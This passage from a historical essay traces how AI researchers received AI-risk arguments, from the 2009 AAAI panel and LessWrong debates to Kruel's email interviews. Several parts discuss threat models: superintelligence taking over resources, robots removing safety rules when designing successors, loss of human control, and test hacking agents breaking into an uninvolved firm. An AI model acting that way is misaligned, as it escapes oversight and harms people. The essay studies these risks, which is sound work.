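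*Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), a *New Scientist* article on the Pasadena session, reported that the panelists all agreed that human-level AI is possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most accepted that a runaway chain of self-improving machines was theoretically possible but did not expect one in the foreseeable future, because no existing project seemed likely to lead to a system that could improve itself. Dietterich added that much AI research was aimed at "idiot-savants", systems that do one narrow task well.

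That is a proper reason, and others can check it. It also fits the field that Wagstaff and Brooks describe. Together with the chairs' report, it can be compared with the five steps of the institute's argument.

| Step in the institute's argument | The panel's recorded view | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AGI | Possible in principle, in 20 to 1,000 years | Campbell |
| 2. Self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion | Possible in theory, but no current project points that way | Campbell |
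| 3. High intelligence can go with almost any goal | None | – |
| 4. A powerful machine endangers people through indifference | General scepticism about large-scale loss of control, with no discussion of indifference | Horvitz and Selman |
| 5. Safe goals are hard to specify, so the theory must start early | Research on verifying complex systems is worthwhile | Horvitz and Selman |

The panelists' one recorded reason was that an intelligence explosion was not close in 2009, but the institute had not claimed that it was. A panelist who expected human-level AI in 1,000 years could sensibly leave the problem to others. One who expected it in 20 years, within the working life of the panel's younger members, would have found little reassurance in "no current project".

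The panelists published no answer to the institute's central claims about goals. They rejected the conclusion without addressing steps 3 and 4, so they dismissed the danger in the sense used here. This judgment applies only to what they published. The 25 able people on the panel must have raised more arguments during several months of email and a weekend of discussion.

### Disagreement within the panel

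One participant's views are on record, and they differ sharply from the chairs' summary. McAllester discussed the singularity with a fellow computer scientist, Lance Fortnow, who described the conversation in a blog post, *The Singularity*, a few days after the New York Times article (Fortnow 2009). According to Fortnow, McAllester would not commit to a date, but he said that computers could outthink humans within the next couple of decades and definitely would eventually. He expected two milestones. The first was that people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second, which would come later, was what he called the AI chain reaction, in which a computer builds a better version of itself, which then does the same.

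The chain reaction is the same idea as Good's intelligence explosion. So the subgroup reported scepticism about an intelligence explosion even though its leader thought there would be one. Fortnow disagreed with the leader and believed that people think in ways that no computer can.

The chairs wrote of "overall" scepticism, which would have been accurate even if 20 panelists had thought an intelligence explosion very unlikely and five had thought it certain. Readers of the report could not have guessed that the minority included McAllester. His dissent makes the advice to reassure the public that radical outcomes were unlikely look less like the settled judgement of a field.

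### What the panelists had read

Horvitz and Selman write that participants reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, but they do not list any. AAAI's page has no reading list either, and McAllester mentions no authors in Fortnow's account.

Most panelists seem not to have known the institute's work. The terms of reference refer to Good and Vinge, and panelists could have learned about the intelligence explosion from these two without having heard of Yudkowsky. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* came out in 2008, the year the panel began its discussions. Russell and Norvig, who brought the chapter to the wider field's attention, were not on the panel, and the third edition of their textbook came out after the Asilomar meeting.

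There is also evidence for the opposite view. Thrun knew of the institute from its Summit. Horvitz had followed the public debate closely enough to feel that AAAI should respond to it. In slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled years later that warnings of risk had come from outside AI and that the panelists had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He did not say whose warnings he meant. They could have been the institute's or those of Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, whom the New York Times named as a scientist who found Vinge's vision plausible and unnerving.

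It is therefore impossible to say whether the panel as a whole was unaware of the institute or knew its work and left it out. This probably varied among panelists. Selman's recollection does show that the panelists knew somebody outside the field was warning of danger, and that the tone of the warnings put them off.

### The press and LessWrong

The New York Times article appeared online on 25 July 2009 and on the front page the next day. It opened with robots that find their own electrical sockets, computer viruses that nobody can stop, and drones that come close to killing autonomously. According to the newspaper, the panelists had generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences or of the internet spontaneously becoming intelligent, and were more worried about criminals, lost jobs and autonomous weapons.

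Horvitz also offered an explanation of why people believed in the singularity. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, and he compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will soon lift the faithful up to heaven. Even if he was right about the believers' psychology, that would not help anyone decide whether a machine that can design machines would improve itself quickly. But the remark shows how the chair of the study saw the people he was responding to. He had not ruled out danger, since he also told the newspaper that some AI research might one day have to take place in a high-security laboratory.

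Mitchell said the meeting had changed his thinking. He had gone in optimistic about AI and convinced that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He came out wanting to speak up more, in particular about the huge amounts of data that companies and others collect about people's lives. His new concern was privacy, and it did not mean he had adopted the institute's view.

The report came up on LessWrong in November 2009, in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky why most academic experts who had considered his main arguments disagreed with him. When Yudkowsky asked who these experts were, Hanson said he was relying on informal conversations and would not name anyone. Yudkowsky answered that he knew of no academics who had even tried to consider the arguments, apart from Hanson, Bostrom and Bostrom's colleagues.

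Hanson then brought up the panel, saying that surely some of its members had considered Yudkowsky's arguments to some degree. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't particularly looked at the report, but he thought that others at the institute had and would have told him if they had found any serious analysis in it. Hanson pointed to the chairs' description of the intelligence explosion and found it hard to believe that the panelists had missed the basic idea that the growth of intelligence could depend on the level already reached. Yudkowsky said that he could see no arguments in it. He respected Horvitz, but in his experience academics who encountered the subject made snap judgements. He thought they gained no status by getting it right and had every incentive to dismiss anything that sounded silly.

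Both men had a point, and they were partly talking about different things. Hanson thought that if 25 distinguished experts doubt your conclusion, their doubt is evidence against it, even if they don't explain their reasons. Yudkowsky cared about arguments and saw no way to learn from experts who gave none. He was right that the text contains almost nothing to reply to. But he was guessing when he attributed this to snap judgements, and the guess was convenient because it let him ignore the most distinguished sceptics available. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had not asked any of the panelists for their reasons. Yudkowsky could have emailed Horvitz to find out whether they had any.

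Another commenter in the same thread explained the supposed snap judgements more sympathetically. Academics had seen many false claims about AI, and they might have learned rules of thumb to avoid losing prestige by association with the next one. That would fit the history of broken promises that Open Philanthropy later compiled. It would also mean that the panelists had a sensible reason for their doubts, though it would be a reason to distrust forecasters in general and would not show a mistake in the institute's argument.

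In May 2010 a LessWrong reader found the report on another website and wondered how everyone had missed it. The reader had also searched for a justification of the panel's position and found none. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already discussed the report, but their exchange was buried in a thread of several hundred comments. A regular visitor to the institute's own community blog had missed AAAI's verdict on the institute's subject for nine months, so it is plausible that AI researchers missed the institute's reports.

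Hibbard, who had already criticised the institute's theory, objected to the report for a different reason. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010) grouped the panel with Kurzweil as people trying to calm the public. Hibbard accepted that humans might keep control of their machines, but asked which humans would. He argued that machines that obey their owners could still put millions out of work, support dictators with robot armies, and divide society into classes by the size of the artificial brain each person could afford. He wanted a public debate based neither on film plots nor on assurances that people are in control.

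Hanson also used the panel's report against the institute, citing it in a public debate with Yudkowsky in June 2011, according to a listener's notes in the discussion of *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. The listener describes it as a paper that "rails against alarmism", a strong description of a text that reports scepticism in one sentence and calls for research in the next.

### The commentaries of 2012

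*Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the report with two short commentaries. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, wrote the critical one. He read the report as an expression of the field's disappointment and frustration. In his view, researchers had waited decades for a breakthrough that had not come, so they had come to think of AI as the narrow systems they could build. Arel thought a breakthrough might well come fairly soon. He put his hopes in neuroscience and in what he called deep machine learning, which uses layered systems loosely modelled on the brain's cortex.

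He proposed that researchers assume human-level AI is plausible and ask how long people could steer its development, whether anyone could keep the technology from adversaries, and whether the machines' interests would conflict with ours. He added that the machines' intelligence need not be humanlike, which is a step towards the institute's third claim. He warned that simply dismissing such scenarios might be a historic mistake.

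Vernor Vinge, named in the terms of reference as a prophet of the singularity, was much milder. He agreed with the panel that AI research is only one part of a very large human undertaking, and that better collaboration between people and machines matters. He thought this collaboration and continued discussion of the subject were the most important ways to secure a good outcome. The institute had been giving largely unheeded warnings for twelve years, but Vinge wrote that nobody needed to cry in the wilderness, because more and more people would join in over time, mostly for happy reasons.

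The Singularity Institute's contribution to the volume, by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), restates the case for an intelligence explosion and recommends ways to make a controlled one more likely. The same book reprints the AAAI panel chairs' sceptical text, but the chairs had written it three years earlier, so the reprint was not a reply to the institute.

### What the panelists said later

Selman gives the fullest explanation of why the mood among the panelists began to change within a few years. He recalls in his slides that the general feeling in 2009 was that the field's progress called for careful study but not urgent action. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. Researchers had developed planning, reasoning and search assuming that something else would give the machine a description of its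 surroundings. Selman notes that even Stanley, the car Thrun's team built for a 2005 race, drove more or less blind. Once systems could see and hear, they could apply all the older techniques to what they perceived.

He also lists more data and computing power, and heavy commercial investment. He admits that the success of neural networks surprised the field, since many researchers had given up on them. The only reason the panelists gave in 2009 was that they had looked at existing projects and seen nothing that might lead to self-improving machines. The field's surprise weakens that reason, because the core ideas behind the next advance had been in print since the 1980s.

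On Selman's account, researchers changed their minds because machines got better, not because any argument or paper from the institute or anyone else persuaded them. That supports the view that the panel's scepticism had been mainly about timing. Someone who rejected the institute's argument because they believed high intelligence must bring good values, for example, would have had no reason to reconsider when computers got better at recognising images.

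Selman then recommended building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate modules to monitor a running system. He headed this proposal "Friendly AI by design" and credited the idea to Russell. The institute had been using the term "Friendly AI" this way since 2001. Selman may have first heard it from Russell, whose textbook discusses it and cites Yudkowsky. If so, the institute's idea had reached one of the panel's chairs without being credited to the institute, and a count of citations would not show this influence.

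Horvitz's views changed less. In 2014 he set up the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, which commissions a report on AI and society every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the project back to the AAAI panel and suggests topics for it, including the loss of control of AI systems. He writes that superintelligences could fail to act as humans wish and could threaten humanity, and that this could happen slowly and insidiously or quickly. He asks whether such outcomes are possible, how they might arise, and what research would help.

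These questions were in the panel's 2008 terms of reference. The interim report had answered them with scepticism, but Horvitz now left them open. He still wrote as much about anxieties as about dangers. He wrote that people's fears needed attention "even if they are unwarranted", and that studies might calm them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible. He expected the harm from delays in deploying useful AI to keep outweighing the concerns some had voiced. He also worried that fear of losing control might slow or stop valuable research. AI researchers had an obvious interest in preventing that, which gives some support to the suspicion that the panel's outreach advice was partly about protecting the field.

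Grosz, who chaired the new study's standing committee, described the AAAI panel in a 2015 presentation titled *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The panel findings she listed include differences of opinion within AI about loss of control and about dystopian and utopian futures. This account fits McAllester's conversation with Fortnow better than "overall skepticism" does. However, her list may partly reflect hindsight, because it gives deep learning as an example of a technical surprise, and the 2009 report does not mention deep learning. She also asked her audience to think of a costly or catastrophic outcome of AI systems and of ways to make it less likely.

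Grosz reported that the panelists had seen clear value in repeating the exercise. AAAI convened another presidential panel in 2025, on the future of AI research. Judging by its title, that panel focused on the research, whereas Horvitz's had started from public fears.

McAllester came closest to the institute's position. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a blogger's collection of statements by prominent researchers, quotes a newspaper article in which he calls the singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario". On his own blog he wrote that most academic computer scientists dismiss any talk of real success in AI, that nobody can predict when human-level AI will come, and that it is therefore prudent to consider "friendly AI". Unlike the institute, he thought the early stages of AGI would be safe and would let researchers test their ideas before the dangerous stages arrived.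 The institute would have replied that a machine may behave well only until it is strong enough not to. Still, McAllester had identified a particular step in the argument and given a reason to doubt it, which the panel had failed to do even though he led the relevant subgroup.

Other panelists stayed sceptical or became combative. By 2015 Ng was journalists' standard example of a working researcher who had no patience for warnings about superintelligence. Slate Star Codex complained that they kept quoting him and a few others as if they represented the whole field. In 2016 Etzioni argued publicly with Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe in *MIT Technology Review*. In his reply, printed with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell 2016), he apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.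 Some of the field's senior members were evidently still reacting to Bostrom personally.

In 2013, Thrun took part in a panel that Russell organised at IJCAI. Bryson (2013) recalls in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that five speakers had at most ten minutes each, followed by about 45 minutes of "intense but cordial" discussion. One of the speakers was Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. At IJCAI in 2009, the AAAI panelists had described outsiders' fears, but no such outsider was among the speakers. Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman helped with the 2015 list of research priorities, which cited the Singularity Institute's reports.

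### Malware and loss of control

The panelists took the malicious use of AI more seriously than the singularity. Tambe's subgroup considered how criminals or hostile governments might use AI in computer viruses that learn about their victims over a long time and then secretly do costly damage. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack in 2009, but they wanted research on defences to begin before there was one. Campbell describes a virus that would infect someone's phone, read their messages and learn to impersonate them. Most of the researchers thought they could build it, and Mitchell said that if they could, organised crime could too.

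The panelists were willing to recommend research on "criminal AI", a threat that did not yet exist, based on reasoning alone. They could picture it in detail, and it needed only modest extensions of techniques they already used, whereas the machine the institute described needed techniques that nobody had. Horvitz returned to criminal AI in 2014 and imagined malware that experiments on people to improve its skills. Both times he treated it separately from loss of control, since somebody would have chosen to release the malware.

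The two dangers could also overlap. Suppose a company is testing how well its AI agents can hack, and the agents break into the computers of a firm that had no part in the test. The attack would fall partly under the panel's warning about AI-driven malware and partly under loss of control, since nobody chose it. It would still be far short of the large-scale loss of control, or the intelligence explosion, that the panel was sceptical about.

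## Alexander Kruel's emailed questions to AI researchers, 2011–2013

In 2009 Hanson criticised Yudkowsky for doubting that the AAAI panelists had reasons when he had not asked any of them. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing AI researchers a list of questions about when machines would match human abilities, whether such machines would rapidly improve themselves, and whether they might wipe out humanity. He published the answers of everyone who gave permission. The series ran until 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), an index of the posts.

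The interviews show what several dozen people thought of the institute's conclusions, but less about what they thought of its arguments, because Kruel's email did not include any.

### Kruel's dealings with the institute

Kruel was a very active member of LessWrong and a critic of the institute. He said he had no way of knowing whether Yudkowsky's claims about AI were right, so he wanted to hear from people who worked in the field.

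Kruel had no academic position and said he had never claimed to be associated with the institute. But by his own account, he emailed the institute several times for advice on how to answer researchers who had replied, and it knew what his emails looked like. He also pointed out that Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had included the interviews in a list of useful things for volunteers to do. When Kruel asked LessWrong to improve the questions, Muehlhauser wrote his own version.

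The institute therefore knew about the project, encouraged it and had a chance to influence the wording. Nothing in Kruel's comments suggests that the institute commissioned the emails or approved the final text. One LessWrong member reported hearing that the institute was itself quietly approaching some of the more influential research groups.

### The email and its revisions

Kruel addressed his first draft to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and posted it on LessWrong for comments. It quoted the passage about Omohundro's chess program from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The passage also credits Minsky with the similar idea that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might take over the Earth's resources to build itself better supercomputers. The draft then drew Minsky's attention to the institute and its mission, and ended with ten references,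 including a LessWrong wiki page about a machine that makes paperclips.

The final email has none of this. Kruel told researchers that he was conducting an informal interview for a community blog to learn about "the academic perception of artificial general intelligence" and its possible risks. He offered third-party material on request and listed the people he had already interviewed. He did not mention the institute, so a researcher could answer every question without learning that it existed.

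Minsky was the first person Kruel wrote to. He never replied.

Kruel also revised the questions themselves after the first interviews. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Years with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence" | The same, for AI roughly as good as humans "(or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming |
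| Self-improvement | Chance that a human-level AGI with a 100 GB internet connection becomes massively superhuman within hours, days or five years | Chance that an AI with professional human-level reasoning becomes vastly superhuman in the same periods |
| Safety research | Whether to make AI "provably friendly" before attempting AGI | How important it is to research the risks before building such an AI |
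| Extinction | Chance of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI" | Chance of human extinction within 100 years as a result of self-modifying AI that is not provably safe |

Kruel dropped questions about milestones, how AI compared with other threats, and whether people were aware enough of the risks. He asked instead how hard it would be to get from human-level AI to something substantially better, and whether machines would ever far outperform people at academic research.

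Some changes to the questions came from readers and respondents. A LessWrong commenter proposed the words "or better, perhaps unevenly", because no real machine was likely to match people in every ability at once. Kruel added "within 100 years" after Kevin Korb of Monash University pointed out that the probability of humans eventually going extinct is 1.

For a while Kruel also asked whether researchers knew about theoretical designs for an ideal AI, such as the Gödel machine or AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent. The LessWrong member who suggested this wanted to remind specialists that progress in AI could mean more than refining existing systems. Someone else warned that even open-minded machine-learning researchers thought AIXI was silly. Donald Loveland, an expert on automated theorem proving who had been retired for ten years, said he had not known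 of Hutter until Kruel's email.

### "Not provably non-dangerous"

Kruel's question about extinction was conditional on badly done AI, which he defined in the earlier version as "AGI capable of self-modification that is not provably non-dangerous". He kept the phrase in the later version and added "if that is even possible".

Several researchers doubted that an AI could be proved friendly. Leo Pape, who worked in Schmidhuber's group, wrote that proof was for mathematics and that people could not prove anything about how even the simplest machines operate. Korb agreed that little is provable outside mathematics. Laurent Orseau, an AGI researcher, thought that the only provably friendly AI was a dead one, and suggested asking for a very small probability of harm instead.

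If they were right, the condition excluded almost nothing, since nobody could prove any AGI safe. Kruel was then in effect asking how likely humanity was to die out if anyone built a self-modifying AGI. But "badly done" suggests careless engineering, so a researcher who expected engineers to be careful might have thought the question concerned an unusual accident. The institute regarded anything short of a very strong guarantee as badly done, for the reasons in step 5 of its argument, but the email didn't explain this.

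The question was also conditional on someone building such an AI. A researcher who saw a 10 per cent chance of that happening this century, and a 50 per cent chance that the AI would then kill everybody, should have answered 50 per cent, even though the overall risk would be only 5 per cent. Some respondents seem to have given the overall figure. John Tromp, a computer scientist who studied the game of Go, replied that machines would not match humans' ability to hasten their own extinction in his lifetime, which was mainly a remark about timing.

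### What the researchers answered

Kruel published 22 people's answers in four group posts. The first had answers from Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories, Tim Finin of the University of Maryland and Pat Hayes, a veteran of AI research. The second had Nils Nilsson, Peter Bentley, David Plaisted and Hector Levesque, and the third had Paul Cohen, Alan Bundy, Pei Wang, J. Storrs Hall and William Uther. The fourth had ten people, several of whom were trying to build AGI. Kruel also published individual interviews, including ones with Michael Littman, Shane Legg and Schmidhuber.

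The table shows the answers of 13 people from the first, second and fourth posts.

| Respondent | Even chance of human-level AI | Rapid self-improvement | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohrer | 2052 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Finin | In 100 years | 0.0001 within hours or days, 0.01 within five years | 0.001 |
| Hayes | Rejected the question | Zero | Zero |
| Nilsson | 2050 | 5% within hours, 50% within days, 90% within five years | 0.01% this century |
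| Levesque | "No idea" | "Good" | Low |
| Korb | 2200 | Near 0% if people copy brains, otherwise hard to guess | No figure |
| Peter Gacs | No figure | Rejected the scenario | Near 1% |
| Michael Dyer | No figure | No answer | Depends on "our robot masters" |
| Loveland | In over 100 years | No figure | Ultimately 95% |
| Eray Ozkural | 2030 | 10% for a thousandfold gain within five years | No figure |
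| Orseau | 2032 | No sudden explosion expected | Low if people take the risk seriously |
| Richard Loosemore | 2020 | Near certainty | Rejected the question |
| Monica Anderson | 2026 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The third group was also mostly unworried about extinction, judging by the shortened answers in *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, which studies forecasts about AI. Cohen put the chance of extinction "near zero". Uther did not think machines were very likely to run amok as in the *Terminator* films. Hall thought extinction unlikely but conceivable, most probably as a result of one military making AI part of a doomsday device and another calling its bluff. Wang, who also had a long published dialogue with Muehlhauser, saw little sense in giving a probability. AI Impacts concluded that most of Kruel's respondents found extinction from human-level AI implausible.

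### The reasons they gave

Rohrer and Finin answered almost entirely with numbers. Rohrer called his "wild-ass guesses" and said he had no scientific answer to any of the questions. Kruel had asked for probabilities without showing them any of the institute's arguments, so it would be a little harsh to say they dismissed those arguments. But their numbers don't show which step they thought was wrong.

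Hayes was much ruder and much more informative. He called the idea of extinction "ludicrous" and the singularity nonsensical. He argued that intelligence had too many parts to measure on a single scale, and that machines were already superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. He also said that nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification. Machine learning did not count, in his view, because a learning system is the same system afterwards: "When we learn, we get more informed, but not more intelligent". This directly answered step 2. An institute supporter could have replied that a program able to redesign its own learning method would be doing something different from ordinary learning.

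Hayes also imagined a superintelligent machine as an unworldly scholar who answers people's questions, has no ambitions, and feels neither friendly nor unfriendly towards anyone. He saw no danger in such a machine. The institute agreed that the machine would feel no malice, but thought its indifference made it dangerous. A LessWrong commenter replied that a machine that cared only about answering a hard question would gather as many resources as it could to answer it. Hayes had described the starting point of step 4 quite accurately, but apparently did not know the step.

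Bentley, of University College London, agreed with Hayes and said a pot plant was more likely than an AI to take over the world. He saw danger only in stupid AI that people relied on too much. He added that humans were the ultimate killers, so any intelligent computer would be friendly in order to stay out of their way. That might hold for a machine weaker than humanity, but the institute was worried about a stronger one.

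Other respondents accepted rapid self-improvement and still did not share the institute's fears. Levesque thought the chances of it were good, because a human-level machine should learn what people know faster than people did. But he considered climate problems and microbiology much more likely to cause extinction, and thought that if humanity survived those, surviving AI would be comparatively easy. The panel, by contrast, had doubted whether an intelligence explosion was close.

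Loosemore, a lecturer working on AGI, was nearly certain of rapid self-improvement and considered safety research "absolutely essential". He rejected the extinction question because he thought an AI with unstable motives would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. He also criticised the institute by name for its "monomaniacal dedication" to what he considered the wrong kind of AI techniques. A LessWrong commenter observed that Loosemore, unlike most of Kruel's other respondents, had been exposed to the institute's ideas for years.

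Orseau, Ozkural and Anderson all expected diminishing returns. Orseau reasoned that natural selection would probably have found any easy way to improve the software of a human-like mind, and that hardware would improve at the computer industry's ordinary pace. Ozkural argued that an exponential increase in computing speed might produce only a linear increase in the complexity of the problems a machine could solve. Anderson thought the world too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much, and said that if an AI did cause trouble, ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of the previous year's best AI could always unplug it.

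These are substantive answers to step 2, and they differ. One objection to Orseau's is that evolution could make only small biological changes in a skull of limited size, while engineers can copy a program or give it more memory. He mentioned both possibilities himself. He also warned that an AGI could gain more power than humanity without being more intelligent, because it could copy itself and travel at the speed of light, so he wanted people to prepare in case he was wrong.

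Ozkural took an AI's goals more seriously than most respondents did. He thought an AI that tried to learn as much as possible about the world might absorb the solar system and then expand into the galaxy. The institute wanted to work out how to make such an agent friendly, but Ozkural advised against building fully autonomous agents at all, because he thought a machine that solved scientific problems on request would be enough.

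Gacs, who studied the theory of computation, doubted that anyone could regulate the process, because people were handing over decisions to machines gradually and gaining an advantage each time. He illustrated this with a story he had thought up almost forty years earlier. At the start of a third world war, the American computer advises its government to drop the first bomb on the Pentagon, and the Soviet computer advises dropping it on the Kremlin. The Americans have the common sense to refuse, but the Soviets obey and win, because the advice was correct on both sides. Machines rule from then on. Gacs put the chance of human extinction near 1 per cent. He thought humans might become irrelevant but expected that nobody would need to eradicate them.

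Dyer disagreed with nearly everyone. He was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if the robots decided to keep some of them. He expected robots designed for their own survival, especially in outer space, to come into conflict with humans. Safety rules would not help, he thought, because the robots would remove them when designing their successors. Loveland's 95 per cent was also a forecast that artificial life would replace humans, but it covered an unlimited period and included "generalized evolution". He felt humanity was safe from an AI takeover this century.

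Dyer and Loveland had therefore reached a conclusion at least as pessimistic as the institute's, but they argued mostly from evolution and did not rely on step 2. Both had long academic careers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that respectable researchers considered such outcomes unthinkable. Loveland also thought it was important to try to make AI friendly, although he did not think anyone could do it.

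### Nilsson and LessWrong

Among the respondents, Nilsson's support mattered most to LessWrong. He was an emeritus professor at Stanford and one of the founding researchers of AI. He had looked at LessWrong and wrote, "Its goals are extremely important!" He worried that such blogs mostly reached people who already agreed with them, and asked how to get Fox News viewers to understand their message.

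Nilsson replaced "human-level" with a test he had proposed earlier, the ability to do around 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing it by 2030 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. He wanted a little more spending on safety immediately and much more as AGI got closer, and he thought awareness of the risks was too low.

LessWrong readers were puzzled that Nilsson gave only a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction this century, when he also gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would become superhuman within five years of passing his test. Even if the 0.01 per cent allows for the possibility that the machines won't exist by 2100, and the chance that they will is 90 per cent, the chance of extinction once they exist is only about 0.011 per cent. One commenter suggested that a machine able to do most jobs might fall well short of general intelligence,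 and that its designers would want it to fill orders for paperclips without maximising the number of paperclips. Nilsson may have thought the same, but he did not give a reason for his estimate.

He recommended an article by Omohundro on the morality of robots and named Wallach and Allen, among others, as people writing about the ethics of machines. He did not mention Yudkowsky or the institute. Even the most sympathetic senior researcher in the group posts had apparently learned about the subject from other sources.

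The sceptics also tended to associate the institute with Kurzweil. Hayes blamed Kurzweil for uninformed fantasies about AI. Dyer referred Kruel to Kurzweil's book for an estimate of when AI would arrive. Gacs had glanced at LessWrong, the institute's community blog, and thought that both it and the questions seemed to be influenced by Kurzweil's books, which he had not read. The confusion over the word "singularity" evidently affected even people who had visited the blog.

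A researcher could therefore have strong opinions about the institute's conclusions without having heard of the institute. Hayes apparently knew nothing of step 4, but he answered step 2 and dismissed the danger as a whole. The four kinds of response describe particular replies better than people.

### The people who declined

At the end of the first post, Kruel printed eleven anonymous replies from people who had not answered the questions or did not want their answers published. They gave various reasons:

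- Four thought the questions did not allow a short or meaningful answer. One found it too hard to qualify comments by email. Another would have needed to write "a little essay".
- Three said it was not their subject. One of them was a roboticist who was "not a futurist" and generally avoided speculation, which is almost exactly the invented example of declining given earlier.
- Two would not speak in public. One worked for a company whose policies prohibited it, and the other did not feel comfortable answering for a public audience.
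- One regarded speculation about AI as a waste of time until somebody comparable to Newton or Einstein made a conceptual breakthrough.
- One gave no reason.

Most of these people simply declined, but a few said more. The person who thought it useless to estimate dates added that human-level AI need not lead quickly to anything better. Many humans had worked on AI for a long time without building a single human, and this respondent saw no reason why a human-level machine should have more luck. This is a rather good answer to step 2. The institute would have replied that a machine could run faster than people and make many copies of itself, but readers would have to decide how much difference that made.

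Another of the four objected that the idea of a "provably friendly" system was meaningless. Like the AAAI panel, the one who was waiting for a new Newton was unworried because no current technique seemed to lead to human-like intelligence.

One of those who pleaded ignorance said that he ought to know more about the subject and was unwilling to give a firm opinion publicly, but that he might say more "in private in a bar". Other researchers who stayed silent could also have had opinions on AI risk that they shared with friends but never put on record because they did not consider themselves qualified.

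None of the eleven said he had read the institute's work and found a mistake in it. None said he had kept quiet out of fear for his reputation, though the person who was uncomfortable with a public audience may have meant something like that. The replies give some support to the view that modesty and dislike of vague questions kept researchers silent, at least when a stranger wrote to them, but little to the view that researchers had secretly refuted the argument.

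Nobody can tell how common these attitudes were, because Kruel did not publish how many people he emailed. He noted that some had not replied and that he still had others to write to. The 36 people on his list would be a healthy response if he wrote to 100, but if he wrote to 400, then 91 per cent declined or ignored him, and the eleven refusals he printed would be a small fraction of that group.

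### The summary figures

AI Impacts counts 37 interviewees, one more than the 36 names on the LessWrong list. Twenty of them gave a complete timeline. The median years were 2025 for a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI, 2035 for a 50 per cent chance and 2070 for a 90 per cent chance. The figures come from Muehlhauser's spreadsheet.

These replies are not a representative sample of views in academic AI. Kruel said he had no well-defined way of selecting people. He wrote to famous people, people he found on Wikipedia or by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning" and AIXI, people LessWrong members suggested, and people linked from those people's websites. He also accepted some who asked to take part. He decided not to write to Goertzel because he thought everyone knew Goertzel's views.

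Searching for AIXI was a good way to find the AGI community. AI Impacts classified 27 participants whose answers were detailed enough for MIRI's collection of forecasts. Ten were AGI researchers, 13 were other AI researchers, one was a futurist and three were none of these. AGI researchers were overrepresented, since they were a tiny part of the field. Kruel's full list also includes people outside AI, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman.

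The mix of respondents makes a large difference to the dates. Eight of the people in the table of answers gave complete timelines. Four of them, Loosemore, Anderson, Ozkural and Orseau, were working on general AI themselves, and their dates for an even chance of success ranged from 2020 to 2032. The other four, Nilsson, Rohrer, Finin and Korb, gave dates between 2050 and 2200. The median is about 2041 for all eight, 2028 for the first four and around 2080 for the rest, so Kruel could have moved the overall median by decades by inviting more people from either group.

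The medians include only people who were willing to name years, so they also exclude those who thought the date impossible to estimate. Levesque said he had no idea, Hayes rejected the concept, and several of the eleven declined for similar reasons.

The answers were also not independent. Kruel's email listed earlier interviewees, and the posts were public. Rohrer had read and enjoyed other people's responses before sending his own, and Bentley said that he agreed with Hayes. Researchers could also see what LessWrong readers wrote about them, and Kruel passed on some of the researchers' reactions. One joked that, given the comments, he might change his mind about letting his answers appear. Another remarked, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Researchers who wanted to avoid such comments could easily decline to answer.

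The answers are more useful as a collection of reasons than as a poll, because a well-explained objection can be worth knowing about even if nobody knows how many other researchers shared it.

### The dispute over the wording

Some LessWrong members thought that the way Kruel wrote to researchers had biased their answers. One wrote that Kruel did not understand the institute's actual claims or the arguments connecting them, and that the style of his letters looked "crankish". The member could hardly think of a better way to prejudice researchers than a wacky letter full of absurd-sounding claims with no coherent structure. Another commenter had already warned, after the second group of interviews, that the series might mainly make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about AI risk. For a time the wiki page about the series described it as "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out".

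Kruel replied that the institute had listed his project among useful work for volunteers and had advised him on replies, and that LessWrong readers had voted the interviews up. On the discussion page of the wiki entry *Interview series on risks from AI*, he wrote that he had twice asked the community to refine the questions and had changed them both times. He considered them neutral and to the point. He also argued that nobody could ask a lot of researchers about this topic without sounding a bit wacky. In his view, the alternatives were to tell researchers to read Yudkowsky's essays, which they had no reason to do, or to trust Yudkowsky without asking them.

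The critics were right about some details. Bentley answered the self-improvement question by saying that self-improvement had nothing to do with internet connections, so the mention of a 100 GB connection had distracted at least one respondent. The word "friendly" misled Hayes, who took it to mean an emotion. Kruel later reworded the questions to remove both problems.

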